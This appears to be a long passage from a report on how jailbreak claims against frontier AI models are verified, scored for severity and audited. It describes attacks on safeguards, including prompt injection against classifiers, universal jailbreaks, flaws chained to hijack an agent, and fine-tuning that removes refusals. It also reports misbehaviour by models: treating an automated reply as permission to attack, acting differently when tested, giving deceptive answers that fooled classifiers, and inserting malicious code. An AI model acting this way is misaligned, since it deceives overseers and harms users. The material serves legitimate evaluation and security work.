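The verifier has to make two baseline comparisons. One is with the same model when nobody uses the technique. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 requests mentioned above to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, without any jailbreak. For 83% of the requests, the grader counted at least one answer as a success. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the earlier study had scored 88% on that model. The jailbreak may have added very little, but the true difference is uncertain because the graders were different and some of the requests were harmless.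 A current frontier model with classifiers would probably resist plain requests much better, and the control attempts would test this.

The other comparison is with weaker public models. The verifier tests those models on the same tasks, with the same tools, number of tries and grader. The tasks must include some that the weaker models cannot do. Anthropic's comparison for Fable 5 included no such tasks.

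Small samples are a serious problem here too. Suppose a weaker public model writes a working exploit in 4 of 50 attempts, against 7 of 50 for the jailbroken one. The confidence interval for the weaker model runs from 3% to 19%, which overlaps heavily with the jailbroken model's interval, so the verifier can't conclude that the jailbreak gives an attacker any advantage. The verifier would need over 400 attempts with each model to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 8% and 14%.

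The verifier should then try the same technique on comparable models from other developers. If it fails, the result is ambiguous. Maple and colleagues note that attacks tuned to one model often transfer badly to others, and that a weaker model may answer harmlessly because it has not understood a disguised request. The verifier should record refusals and confused answers separately, because a clear refusal suggests that the second model's safeguards detected the request, while a confused answer leaves open whether a more capable version of that model would be vulnerable.

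### Testing the fix

After a fix, the verifier repeats the original test on both the old and new safeguards, using the same grader. If the new classifier blocks all 50 attempts, that is good evidence of an improvement over 7 successes, but it does not show that the technique has stopped working. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no success in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three. With no successes in 50 attempts, the true rate could therefore still be as high as about 6%. It takes about 300 attempts without a success to bring that limit down to 1%.

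Supporting a claim that a classifier blocks more than 99% of attempts takes several hundred trials. If 3 of 300 attempts get through, the observed rate is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3% to 2.9%.

These limits apply only to attempts like the ones in the test. The verifier should also try variants, preferably written by someone who has not seen how the developer trained the fix. Their results should be reported separately, because an average over all attempts would hide a few variants that often get through. The verifier should check by hand that each variant still asks for the prohibited result, because a badly altered prompt may fail even on the old safeguards.

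The last part of the test checks whether the new safeguards refuse harmless requests that the old ones allowed. Maple and colleagues warn that developers can make a model look more resistant by training it to reject anything that resembles a jailbreak, even when the request inside it is harmless. Their benchmark does not yet separate these refusals from refusals of harmful content. A verifier can do so by running two sets of harmless requests through the old and new safeguards. One set would be ordinary work, such as debugging, and the other would resemble the jailbreak in form.

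The rule of three also applies to false alarms. If the new classifier blocks none of 300 harmless requests, its false-alarm rate could still be close to 1%. A service that handles a million such requests a day might then block almost 10,000 of them. Developers have plenty of harmless traffic to test on, so the false-alarm rate is one of the easier numbers for them to measure precisely and publish.

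### The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark

MLCommons, an association of companies and researchers, has tried to standardise many of these steps. Its jailbreak benchmark sends a model a set of harmful requests, first unchanged and then with known jailbreaks applied. The Resilience Gap is the share of safe answers to the unchanged requests minus the share of safe answers to the jailbroken ones. The same grader judges both sets of answers, so the gap measures the failures that jailbreaks add to the model's ordinary ones. Goel et al. introduced the measure in version 0.5, and Maple et al. published the first full results a year later. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* gives the average gap for version 0.5.

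| | Version 0.5 (October 2025) | Version 1.0 (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Text models tested | 39 | 8 |
| Requests before any attack | 1,200 | 264 |
| Average Resilience Gap | 19.81 points | 7.57 points |
| Unsafe answers that the grader passed as safe | 17.1% | 16.4% |
| Safe answers that the grader flagged as unsafe | 29.7% | 37.9% |

The smaller gap does not show that models have become safer, because the models, requests, attacks and grader all changed. In version 1.0, attacks raised the average share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%. The three smallest models had an average gap of about 21 points, close to the earlier result. Three larger models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues can't yet say why. The models may have recognised the jailbreaks or failed to understand the altered requests,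 or the grader may have misread their answers.

The grader's published error rates cannot have held for the benchmark's own answers. A grader that flags 37.9% of safe answers should report at least 37.9% unsafe answers even for a perfectly safe model, but this one reported 18.65% under attack. Correcting for the published error rates gives a true rate of about −42%, which is impossible. The association's researchers measured the error rates on 859 human-labelled answers, which probably contained a larger share of difficult cases than the benchmark did. One person labelled most of these answers, though nine reviewers had agreed well on whether the first 40 were unsafe.

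Maple and colleagues accept that the percentages are imprecise but consider the grader stable enough to rank models against a reference system. The ranking would be sound if the grader made the same mistakes on every model. But they admit that its errors may vary with the model and the attack, so small differences in the ranking deserve little weight.

The benchmark helps track whether a developer's safeguards withstand known jailbreaks, but it is less useful for confirming a new report because it covers only single exchanges with open-weight models. Most disputed claims concern hosted models with classifiers. The association also keeps the attack prompts secret to prevent misuse, although approved auditors and researchers can review the evidence.

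### What it means to find nothing

A failed attempt to reproduce a specific claim can be strong evidence against it. If the jailbreak in the example really worked 14% of the time, the verifier would see ten failures in a row about 22% of the time, but 50 in a row only about 0.05% of the time. After 50 failures, the claim is probably false as stated, provided the verifier tested the same system in the same way. Because the reporter may have left out details or the developer may have changed a classifier, the verifier should ask the reporter to repeat the demonstration before rejecting the claim.

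Failing to find any vulnerability proves much less. Anthropic's testers made 198,000 attempts without finding a universal jailbreak. By the rule of three, that would put the success rate of such attempts below about 0.002%, but only for the methods they used. A new method can succeed on the first day, and someone needs to find it only once.

Kaur (2026), who works at a security firm, calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* how much a clean test result should change one's mind. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the odds that its rate of harmful answers is 0.5% rather than 1% rise by a factor of about 14. The odds that the rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1% rise by a factor of only 1.3. For very rare harms, no practical number of fixed prompts would give much reassurance, but Kaur holds that safety tests can still reveal a lot about common failures.

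A skilled attack that fails can give the verifier more evidence than thousands of fixed prompts. In one of Kaur's hypothetical cases, a red team breaks 90% of weak systems and 10% of strong ones. A single failure by this team multiplies the odds that the system is strong by nine. Matching that would take about 4,400 fixed prompts if the weak system gave a harmful answer once in a thousand. An attack that breaks nearly every system, weak or strong, would provide almost no evidence. Nobody knows these percentages for a real red team, because measuring them would require a collection of systems already known to be weak or strong.

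A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that evaluators worry about this, and quotes Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as saying models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" when they believe someone is watching. In a jailbreak test, the model might refuse in the laboratory but comply for a real attacker, leading the verifier to reject a true claim. More attempts would not help much. Kaur argues that if the model follows a single policy whenever it detects a test, further attempts mainly give the verifier more information about that policy.

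Tests can also overstate a jailbreak's success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites research by Panfilov and colleagues in which models gave harmful-sounding but deceptive answers that fooled safety classifiers. A careless verifier would count such answers as successes. The size of either effect in jailbreak tests is uncertain. A verifier can look for both by sending some requests as ordinary customer traffic and comparing the success rates, and by checking whether the supposedly harmful answers actually work.

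Finding no problems is even weaker evidence when the test period is short. According to NPR, the non-profit SecureBio had four business days to test the biological abilities of GPT-6 Astra before its release. A voluntary standard for evaluators says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

### Blind replication by several verifiers

Some published results suggest that jailbreak tests are repeatable. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) re-ran 30 published jailbreaks and obtained success rates that differed from the originals by an average of 5.7 percentage points, with the largest differences at 16 points below and 20 above. Maple and colleagues sometimes could not reproduce published rates, which is unsurprising because they tested newer models and defined success differently. Most of these studies used open-weight models, which researchers can keep unchanged. The studies provide little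 evidence of how far professional verifiers would agree on a disputed claim about a hosted frontier model.

Blind replication would test that. An organiser would give several teams the same set of reported jailbreaks, the same fixed copy of the system and the same written criterion. Some of the reports would be genuine and others would describe techniques known to fail, but the teams would not know which were which. Each team would choose its own new requests and submit its results before seeing anyone else's. The organiser would then shuffle the system's answers from all the teams' tests and have every team grade them. If the teams graded the same answers differently, the criterion or the graders would be at fault. If they agreed on the grades but had obtained very different success rates, the organiser would look for differences in how they ran the tests.

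Some disagreement between teams is inevitable. If a jailbreak's true success rate is 14%, a team that makes 50 independent attempts will see between 3 and 12 successes about 96% of the time. One team could report 8% and another 22% even if neither made a mistake. Giving verifiers false reports would measure how often they confirm a vulnerability that doesn't exist, which agreement on genuine jailbreaks can't measure. Verifiers would have to correctly reject all of about 60 false reports to show that their error rate on such reports is below about 5%.

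No developer or institute appears to have published a trial like this on a frontier model. Developers could limit the danger of leaks by starting with jailbreaks they have already fixed and running them on a stored copy of the old system. The teams could also run the jailbreaks against the new safeguards to check the fixes.

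## How the severity of a vulnerability is scored

A verifier can test whether a vulnerability is real by observing what the model does. Its severity also depends on what attackers can already do, how easily they could learn the technique and how much damage would follow. Verifiers who agree on how often a jailbreak works could therefore still disagree about how serious it is. Most of the Fable 5 dispute was about severity.

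Developers need a way to rank jailbreaks because they can't treat every one as an emergency. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites a proof published in June 2026 by Apostol Vassilev of NIST, the US standards agency, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. If the proof is correct, there will always be another genuine jailbreak to report.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

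In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. An assessor marks a jailbreak on four criteria.

- *Capability gain* is how far one successful use takes an attacker beyond the tools and information they already have. The top mark of 4 is for expert-level output, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences if misused. The mark falls if much of the output is wrong and the attacker needs expertise to pick out what works.
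- *Breadth* is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- *Ease of weaponization* is how little effort and skill it takes to get from the technique to a working attack. A technique that succeeds on the first or second try scores high, and one that needs skilled prompting and many retries scores low.
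- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets full marks. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets 0.

Capability gain concerns skill in hacking rather than skill in using language models, which is covered by ease of weaponization. A jailbreak that only an expert prompter can use might still give an experienced hacker something no other tool offers.

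The assessor adds up the marks, and the total determines the level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Adding marks makes sense on such a scale if each extra mark multiplies the seriousness by roughly the same factor. If that factor were three, a jailbreak with one more mark for capability gain and one more for breadth would be about nine times as serious. But a jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing isn't dangerous, however broad or easy it is, and its marks for breadth and ease could still add up to a higher level. The draft therefore has a separate rule that a capability gain of 0 ends the scoring at CJS-0.

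Reviewers can't lower the calculated level, but they might raise it if a single output is dangerous enough by itself, if no mitigation is likely soon, or if the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with other unfixed findings.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes Anthropic's examples from the two ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4. A harmless example of SQL injection (slipping commands into a database query) like those in common tutorials is CJS-0. For the levels in between, Anthropic said in June that narrow harmful jailbreaks typically have low to moderate severity.

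Anthropic has promised a specific response, immediate preliminary mitigations, only for the most severe class of vulnerability. Its example is a jailbreak already in use, but none of the four criteria covers whether a jailbreak is in use, so a reviewer would have to consider that separately.

### Log4Shell with one input changed

In an appendix, Anthropic applies the scale to its example of a model jailbroken into finding Log4Shell. For a discovery in December 2021, an assessor might give 4 for capability gain, 0 for breadth because the technique finds only this flaw, 1 for ease because it takes many retries, and 0 for discoverability because the reporter has told nobody else. These illustrative marks add up to 5. A reviewer could then raise the level, because a hidden critical flaw in widely used software is one of Anthropic's examples of an output that is severe by itself.

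If the date changes to the present and everything else stays the same, the capability gain is 0, so scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. If the date stays at December 2021 but the technique leaks, discoverability gets full marks and the total score rises.

Amazon's finding could also score at either end of the scale. If Anthropic was right that weaker models could produce everything in the report, the capability gain was 0 and the finding was CJS-0, however easy the technique was to use. If officials were right that the technique exposed some of Mythos's special abilities, the gain was high. Because a capability gain of 0 overrides the other marks, the choice between 0 and 1 can matter more than any of them.

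### The industry version and its rivals

Anthropic received feedback on its draft from its Glasswing partners and the government. It did not name OpenAI among the partners, and no other developer appears to have formally adopted CJS by December 2026. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, has released the first version of its own scale.

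The Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework also scores capability gain, scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. It combines the scores into a rating from low to critical. Tom's Hardware found the two documents strikingly similar but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped write the Forum's framework.

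| | Anthropic's CJS draft | Frontier Model Forum, version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest mark for capability gain | 4: expert-level output, or a large saving of time for experts | 3: abilities similar to those of a model without safeguards |
| Zero for breadth or scope | Works on a single vulnerability | Works for one action or target and can't be adapted |
| Zero for discovery | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | Needs heavy spending on computing, privileged access or specialised infrastructure |

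The Forum's top mark for capability gain is easier to test than whether a jailbreak saves experts time, which takes a trial with experts. A developer can run the same tasks on the jailbroken model and on a copy without safeguards, then compare the results. But a jailbreak could recover all of a weak model's abilities and still give attackers nothing new, so an assessor would first have to apply the Forum's rule for zero, which covers any jailbreak that offers no improvement on existing models and tools.

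The Forum was taking comments on version 1.0 until 21 December and advised against relying on it in the meantime. The industry therefore still had no finished common scale that month. It is unclear whether CAISI or UK AISI will use either draft.

A different approach comes from 0DIN, a programme that collects and discloses AI vulnerabilities. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives this formula for a score from 0 to 10:

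score = 10 × (0.25*V* + 0.15*M* + 0.30*S* + 0.30*D*)

*V* is the share of tested vendors affected, *M* the share of tested models, *S* the share of subjects on which the technique works, and *D* a measure of the prohibited content in the answers. Each runs from 0 to 1. A technique that works on every subject and draws complete answers, but only from one of 31 models and one of five vendors, scores about 6.5. If it worked on every model, it would score 10.

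0DIN's formula has no term for the baseline, so it can rank jailbreaks in the opposite order from CJS. A technique that gets textbook information out of every model could score 10 with 0DIN and CJS-0 with Anthropic. One that works only on the most capable model gets a lower score from 0DIN because it affects a single vendor, although it may give an attacker the largest capability gain. 0DIN's score is more useful for finding out how many companies need a warning, and CJS for judging what an attacker gains from one model.

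### Lessons from scoring software flaws

Raters can disagree about scores on CVSS, the severity scale used for software flaws for nearly two decades, even though many of its questions are technical, such as whether an attacker needs to log in. CJS requires harder judgments, because an assessor has to know what other tools can do and how much they help experts. Under the Forum's scale, two assessors who differ by one mark on each criterion in the same direction would be four marks apart out of twelve. Anthropic accepts that any scoring method will be imperfect but argues that a common way to state approximate severity is still valuable. Separate marks also make it easier to see where two assessors disagree than a single verdict of "minor" would.

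Many organisations misused CVSS, a measure of severity, to decide which flaws to fix first. Resilient Cyber cites research that found this no better than choosing flaws at random. A newer system, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), estimates the probability that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber, EPSS can reduce risk by the same amount with an eighth of the repair work. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced repair deadlines based on CVSS with a decision framework called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC).

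CJS does better than a basic CVSS score here because it includes ease of weaponization and discoverability, which both affect how soon a jailbreak could cause harm. But these two marks estimate the opportunity for misuse, not actual use. And because they are added to the other marks, a devastating technique known to one person can have the same total as a modest one that is widely shared online. The Forum groups its marks under severity and likelihood before combining them, so publishing both subtotals would distinguish these cases. A version of EPSS for jailbreaks would need records of real attacks, most of which are probably in developers' private logs.

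Giving 0 for discoverability when a reporter keeps quiet can understate the risk, because someone else may have found the same technique. If a developer based its rewards on the CJS level, careful reporters would also earn less than careless ones. The cost of finding a jailbreak would be a better measure. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) estimates that a search using known methods found a universal jailbreak for about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so finding one with that search would cost more than $14,200. An attacker with a better method might pay much less for any of these models.

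The same figures show a weakness in measuring severity against a baseline. The Forum counts other models with fewer safeguards among an attacker's alternatives, so if anyone can unlock one company's model for $58, a jailbreak that gives the same help on a better-protected model adds little and may score 0. That score fairly describes what the attacker gains, but it lets one company's poor safeguards lower the ratings of its competitors' jailbreaks. The Forum says a zero does not mean that a jailbreak is harmless, and that developers should handle it under their ordinary policies. Unless they do so consistently, each could cite the others' weaknesses as a reason to do nothing.

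Critics also object that companies are writing the scale for their own products. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* describes Anthropic as trying to set rules for the whole industry, though it agrees that the Fable 5 jailbreak was minor at most. Resilient Cyber accepts a draft by developers as a starting point but thinks a scale they own will lack credibility. Developers can answer that they receive the reports and have to rank them now. But the rule against lowering a calculated level offers weak protection, because a developer that wants a low rating can score capability gain as 0 at the start. The Forum's version reduces Anthropic's influence, but the companies in the association would still rate their own models.

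Resilient Cyber would prefer the work to join an existing effort at a body such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) had reached version 0.8 by mid-2026. The article's author is a founding member of AIVSS, as are representatives of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, NIST and the NSA. A neutral owner would make it harder to change the criteria to suit one company, but a developer could still score jailbreaks of its own models leniently.

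Resilient Cyber also criticises the draft for ignoring where the model is used. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model with control over a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot. A developer can't know the details of every customer's system, so customers would have to adjust the rating themselves. Most organisations never did this with CVSS. Developers could help by publishing one rating for ordinary chat and another for agents with tools.

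### Biology and agents that act alone

CJS and the Forum's framework cover only cybersecurity. Extending them to biology would require changing the criteria as well as the list of tasks. Log4Shell became less useful to attackers as defenders learned to detect it, but a method for making a pathogen may stay dangerous for decades. Breadth would also need a different meaning, because an attacker needs only one complete route to a weapon. Anthropic's draft notes that a broader technique is more likely to cover every step of a multi-step attack. In biology, that coverage would matter more than the number of targets.

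According to *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026), 0DIN's score now covers chemical and biological threats, genetic manipulation and illicit drugs. The score measures how much prohibited content a model produces, which is easier to automate than judging whether the content would help someone build a weapon.

CJS also assumes that a person is using the jailbreak. In UK AISI's testing, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real software project without having been jailbroken to do so. There was no technique to discover or weaponize, so two of CJS's four criteria would not have applied. AIVSS is meant to cover agents that pursue the wrong goals, as well as tampering with training data. An incident that involves both a jailbreak and an agent's own decisions might need two ratings.

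### Testing the raters and fixing the thresholds

A blind trial, like the one suggested for confirming jailbreaks, would be the most useful test of any of these scales. Raters from developers, government institutes and outside organisations would score the same cases using the same success rates and baseline results. Many of the cases should fall near the boundary between 0 and 1 for capability gain.

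Simple percentages of agreement would look too good if most of the jailbreaks were trivial. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two raters, corrects for this:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the raters agree and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. If each rater puts 80% of cases in CJS-0 and 5% in each of the other four levels, they would agree on 65% by chance. If they agree on 80%, kappa is about 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement. A variant of kappa gives partial credit for disagreements between nearby levels, which would be fairer because confusing CJS-3 with CJS-4 is less serious than confusing CJS-0 with CJS-4.

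Developers and governments would also have to agree in advance what each level requires. FAR.AI calls a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. This cut-off is arbitrary, but it is known before the test. A similar rule for responses could set, for each level, whom the developer must notify, how soon it must deploy a mitigation, and when it must restrict or withdraw the model. CNAS would let officials choose the response after assessing the jailbreak, which gives them more flexibility but makes their decision harder to predict.

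In June 2026, Anthropic and the government had not agreed on a severity level at which Fable 5 should go offline. If they had chosen CJS-3, for example, officials would have had to establish the capability gain before acting.

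## How much access a verifier needs

Some severity ratings depend on a test that outsiders can't run without the developer's help. For example, the Frontier Model Forum's top mark for capability gain requires a comparison with a copy of the model without safeguards. If the model is hosted, only its developer can supply that copy. Other claims need much less access, such as the claim that a published prompt still works on the public model, which anyone with an account can check. Developers have reasons to give no more access than a claim requires, because every extra form of access could leak.

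### What each kind of access can confirm

A verifier with an ordinary account on the public interface can confirm that a jailbreak works on the system customers use, with every safeguard in place. Some flaws exist only in that system. For example, OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that UK AISI found configuration errors in OpenAI's products that let malicious content in or out without triggering moderation. A laboratory copy with correctly configured moderation would not have had these errors.

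The next step up is an interface without rate limits or account bans. A jailbreak that succeeds once in 200 attempts is real, but a verifier needs about 600 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once, and the developer may close the account long before that. OpenAI switched off its bans for UK AISI. Testing without bans makes the results harder to interpret, because bans are also a safeguard. Towards the end of the work, developing a universal jailbreak set off so many moderation flags that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they finished. A verifier who works without bans should therefore report how many flags the technique raised. Bans give less protection once a technique is public, since people who copy it can skip the trial and error.

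A verifier who can switch off each safeguard separately can find weaknesses that the other safeguards would hide. Suppose a classifier misses a whole class of requests about malware, but the model refuses them anyway. From outside, the verifier sees only refusals. The verifier can find the gap by putting the same classifier in front of a "helpful-only" model, a version not trained to refuse.

Results from tests without safeguards are easy to misread because they show what a model can do, but not whether the public can make it do so. In December 2026, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that the models' safeguards were off. OpenAI replied that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the released model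 has stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*. To show a vulnerability, someone would have to get past the released model's safeguards and then repeat the exercise.

Classifier scores show how close a safeguard came to failing. A classifier can score each request and block those above a threshold. After a fix, it might block all 300 test attempts but with scores only just above the threshold, so a slightly reworded request would get through. A verifier who sees only the refusals can't confirm that weakness.

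Reasoning traces, the working a model writes out before it answers, can show why it misbehaved. When UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, with the cyber classifiers off, the model often asked for permission before it attacked simulated software and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model sometimes took this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A verifier who saw only the messages might have concluded that the model had misunderstood the reply.

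Other weaknesses appear only when someone changes the model or looks inside it. Further training (fine-tuning) on a few harmful examples can undo most of a model's refusal training, and a verifier can confirm this only by fine-tuning the model. This weakness matters most if customers can fine-tune the model or if its weights (the numbers that training sets inside the model) might leak. Access to the weights gives a verifier the best chance of finding a backdoor whose trigger nobody knows. If a reporter supplies the trigger, the verifier can test it with a public account.

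A verifier needs training records, logs and access to staff to check claims about the past. Tracing a backdoor to the poisoned text that caused it requires the training data. If a jailbreak worked on a configuration that the developer has since replaced without keeping a copy, the logs may be the only remaining evidence.

### The argument that outside queries are not enough

The debate about access largely goes back to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). The paper calls access "black-box" if auditors can only send inputs and read outputs, "white-box" if they have full access to the model's workings, and "outside-the-box" if they can see documents, data and other records. At the time, publicly known outside audits of the leading proprietary models had been mainly black-box. Companies had also lobbied for limits on auditors' access.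 In 2021 Google told the European Union, without giving evidence, that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than reading its source code.

Casper and his co-authors point out that a model has far too many possible inputs to test them all. An auditor has to guess which ones matter, and can easily miss jailbreaks and backdoors that ordinary tests don't trigger. White-box access makes the search more efficient because the auditor can calculate how each small change to an input would affect the output, and use this to guide the search for failures. The auditor can also alter the model's internal state, which sometimes exposes failures that are hard to reach with text.

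White-box access may also help show that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to users' political views. Tests of the model's outputs can only accumulate examples in which it doesn't. Showing that the model's internal state contains no trace of whether the user is conservative or liberal would be much stronger evidence. Casper and colleagues admit that methods for reading a model's internal state are imperfect and hard to apply to large models. Asking the model isn't a reliable alternative, because models' explanations of their decisions often don't match how they reached them. Verifiers should be similarly cautious about reasoning traces.

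*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) partly answers this argument. It treats outside queries as the minimum access for any audit and points out that they show how the system would really behave, with less risk than deeper access. It then considers which situations call for more than queries.

How much access a verifier needs depends on whether the claim is that a vulnerability exists or that it doesn't. One genuine success through the public interface is enough to confirm a reported jailbreak. If a developer says it has fixed a whole class of jailbreaks, outside queries can refute the claim but never fully confirm it, and classifier scores or internal access would make it easier to check. Casper and colleagues are mostly concerned with finding unknown problems and ruling them out, where their case for deeper access is strongest.

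### What evaluators receive in practice

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three levels. These describe what an evaluator receives, whereas the AALs proposed by Brundage and colleagues describe how much confidence an audit gives.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries, helpful-only versions, reasoning traces, classifiers on or off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, word probabilities, classifier responses | The model's full internal state, direct access to the classifiers |
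| Information | Standing instructions, safeguard designs and performance, summary statements about internal tests | Tool settings, detailed methods of internal tests | Breakdown of training data, full internal reports and transcripts |
| Time | At least 20 business days | No extra time | More than 20 business days |

The 20 days come from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which asks developers to give evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock and his co-authors consider AL1 suitable for minor updates and think companies could already provide AL2. Evaluators have usually received less time than either level requires. Those who tested Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had about a week, and SecureBio had less with GPT-6 Astra. In a few weeks or less, evaluators can usually find only obvious vulnerabilities, because they can't design new tests or repeat failed ones.

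Verifiers have also had limited information. OpenAI once told METR that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's internal results, which was useful, but METR had no way to check it. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues had found no case in public information of outside evaluators trying white-box access on a closed model, though private arrangements may have gone further.

Deeper access can partly make up for a short test. A verifier who can read the probability of each next word can use far fewer samples to estimate how likely a given answer is. But one form of access can't always replace another. Some backdoors would remain very hard to find through queries even if the verifier had the full training data.

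### What CAISI and UK AISI received and found

The government institutes have had some of the deepest access described in public. By September 2025, Anthropic had given CAISI and UK AISI several versions of its models, from unprotected to fully protected, so that testers could develop an attack on a less protected version and refine it against more protected ones. It also supplied live classifier scores, the design of the safeguards, a list of known vulnerabilities, and its detailed rules on prohibited content. In the most intensive periods, the teams communicated daily.

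The testers found that some classifiers were vulnerable to prompt injection, which Anthropic patched. Other classifiers missed disguised requests, so Anthropic improved detection. The testers also developed a universal jailbreak that exposed a more general weakness, and Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of blocking only that jailbreak.

UK AISI tested OpenAI's biological safeguards from May to August 2025, much longer than the usual evaluation, though on a changing series of prototypes. It could read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for misuse, as well as OpenAI's internal policy on biological misuse. It produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI fixed some problems in its products and in how it enforced its policies, and trained certain classifiers further. It then used UK AISI's universal jailbreaks to measure whether its monitors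 had improved.

CAISI studied an early version of ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user, then attacked the released version and found two security flaws. These flaws could have let a skilled attacker control the computer during a session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. They at first appeared useless because of other protections, but CAISI then combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, and the complete attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report.

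OpenAI says CAISI initially thought the flaws could not be exploited, while CyberScoop attributes that opinion to OpenAI's engineers. Either way, a verifier who tested each flaw separately could have dismissed a serious report. In this case, understanding the whole system seems to have mattered more than access to the model's weights.

Anthropic says deeper access led to more sophisticated discoveries, and OpenAI says some failures would have been much harder to find without it. OpenAI adds that real attackers lack these advantages, so a flaw found this way may be less urgent than one found from outside. Neither company can show how much the access contributed, because no similar team looked for the same flaws without it. The details come from the companies being tested. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that it had access to non-public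 tools and safeguard details, but refers readers to the companies' posts for the findings. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) does the same.

CAISI has since signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Developers frequently give it models with reduced or no safeguards, and it can test them in classified environments, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. UK AISI's access has been less stable. In September 2026, US officials reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American authorities had tested them (ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, citing Politico). The administration had reversed the request by 11 October, according to a *Telegraph* report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's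 testing of AI models* (2026).

### Why developers limit access

The most serious risk is theft of the weights, because a thief could run the model without any of the developer's safeguards. An evaluator could pose this risk even without a copy, because enough data about a model's internal state can let someone reconstruct parts of it. Even word probabilities can reveal details of its size and design. Evaluators who work for several companies might also unintentionally carry trade secrets between them.

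Dangerous methods can also leak, because records of classifier tests show which attacks work. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to prepare a cyberattack. Honest evaluators can cause accidents too, as happened in UK AISI's tests of Mythos 5.

Finally, access takes staff time. Engineers have to build special interfaces, supervise the work and answer questions, often just before a release. A longer evaluation may delay the launch, or the model may change so much in the meantime that the results no longer describe it.

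Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks with confidentiality agreements, limited accounts and a staff member assigned to the evaluators. Casper and colleagues add that a developer's own employees may be more likely than auditors to pass know-how to competitors, because AI companies regularly recruit from each other. That is plausible for trade secrets but less reassuring for a working biological jailbreak, where one leak could do great harm. However, confirming a reported jailbreak rarely requires the weights. Old configurations, logs and classifier scores would often be enough, so the danger of theft doesn't justify refusing every request.

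### Secure rooms and remote tests

The simplest protection is a secure room at the developer's premises. The developer screens the auditors, gives them accounts that expire automatically, keeps out devices that could copy files, and records what the auditors do. Auditors can then work directly with the model while the weights stay on the company's servers. The International Atomic Energy Agency, whose more than 300 inspectors visit nuclear sites, is a precedent. Travel makes this expensive, and a company that controls the room can see what the auditors are looking for.

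Remote access avoids the travel. In one design, auditors get a mock version of the model and data, which they can examine freely while they write their tests. They submit the finished tests, which then run on the real model. Casper and colleagues consider designing an interface that is both flexible and secure an open research problem. CAISI has an agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit, to study such methods, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*. ExecutiveGov reports that OpenMined's software, PySyft, lets researchers analyse confidential data without seeing or copying it.

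### Attested audits

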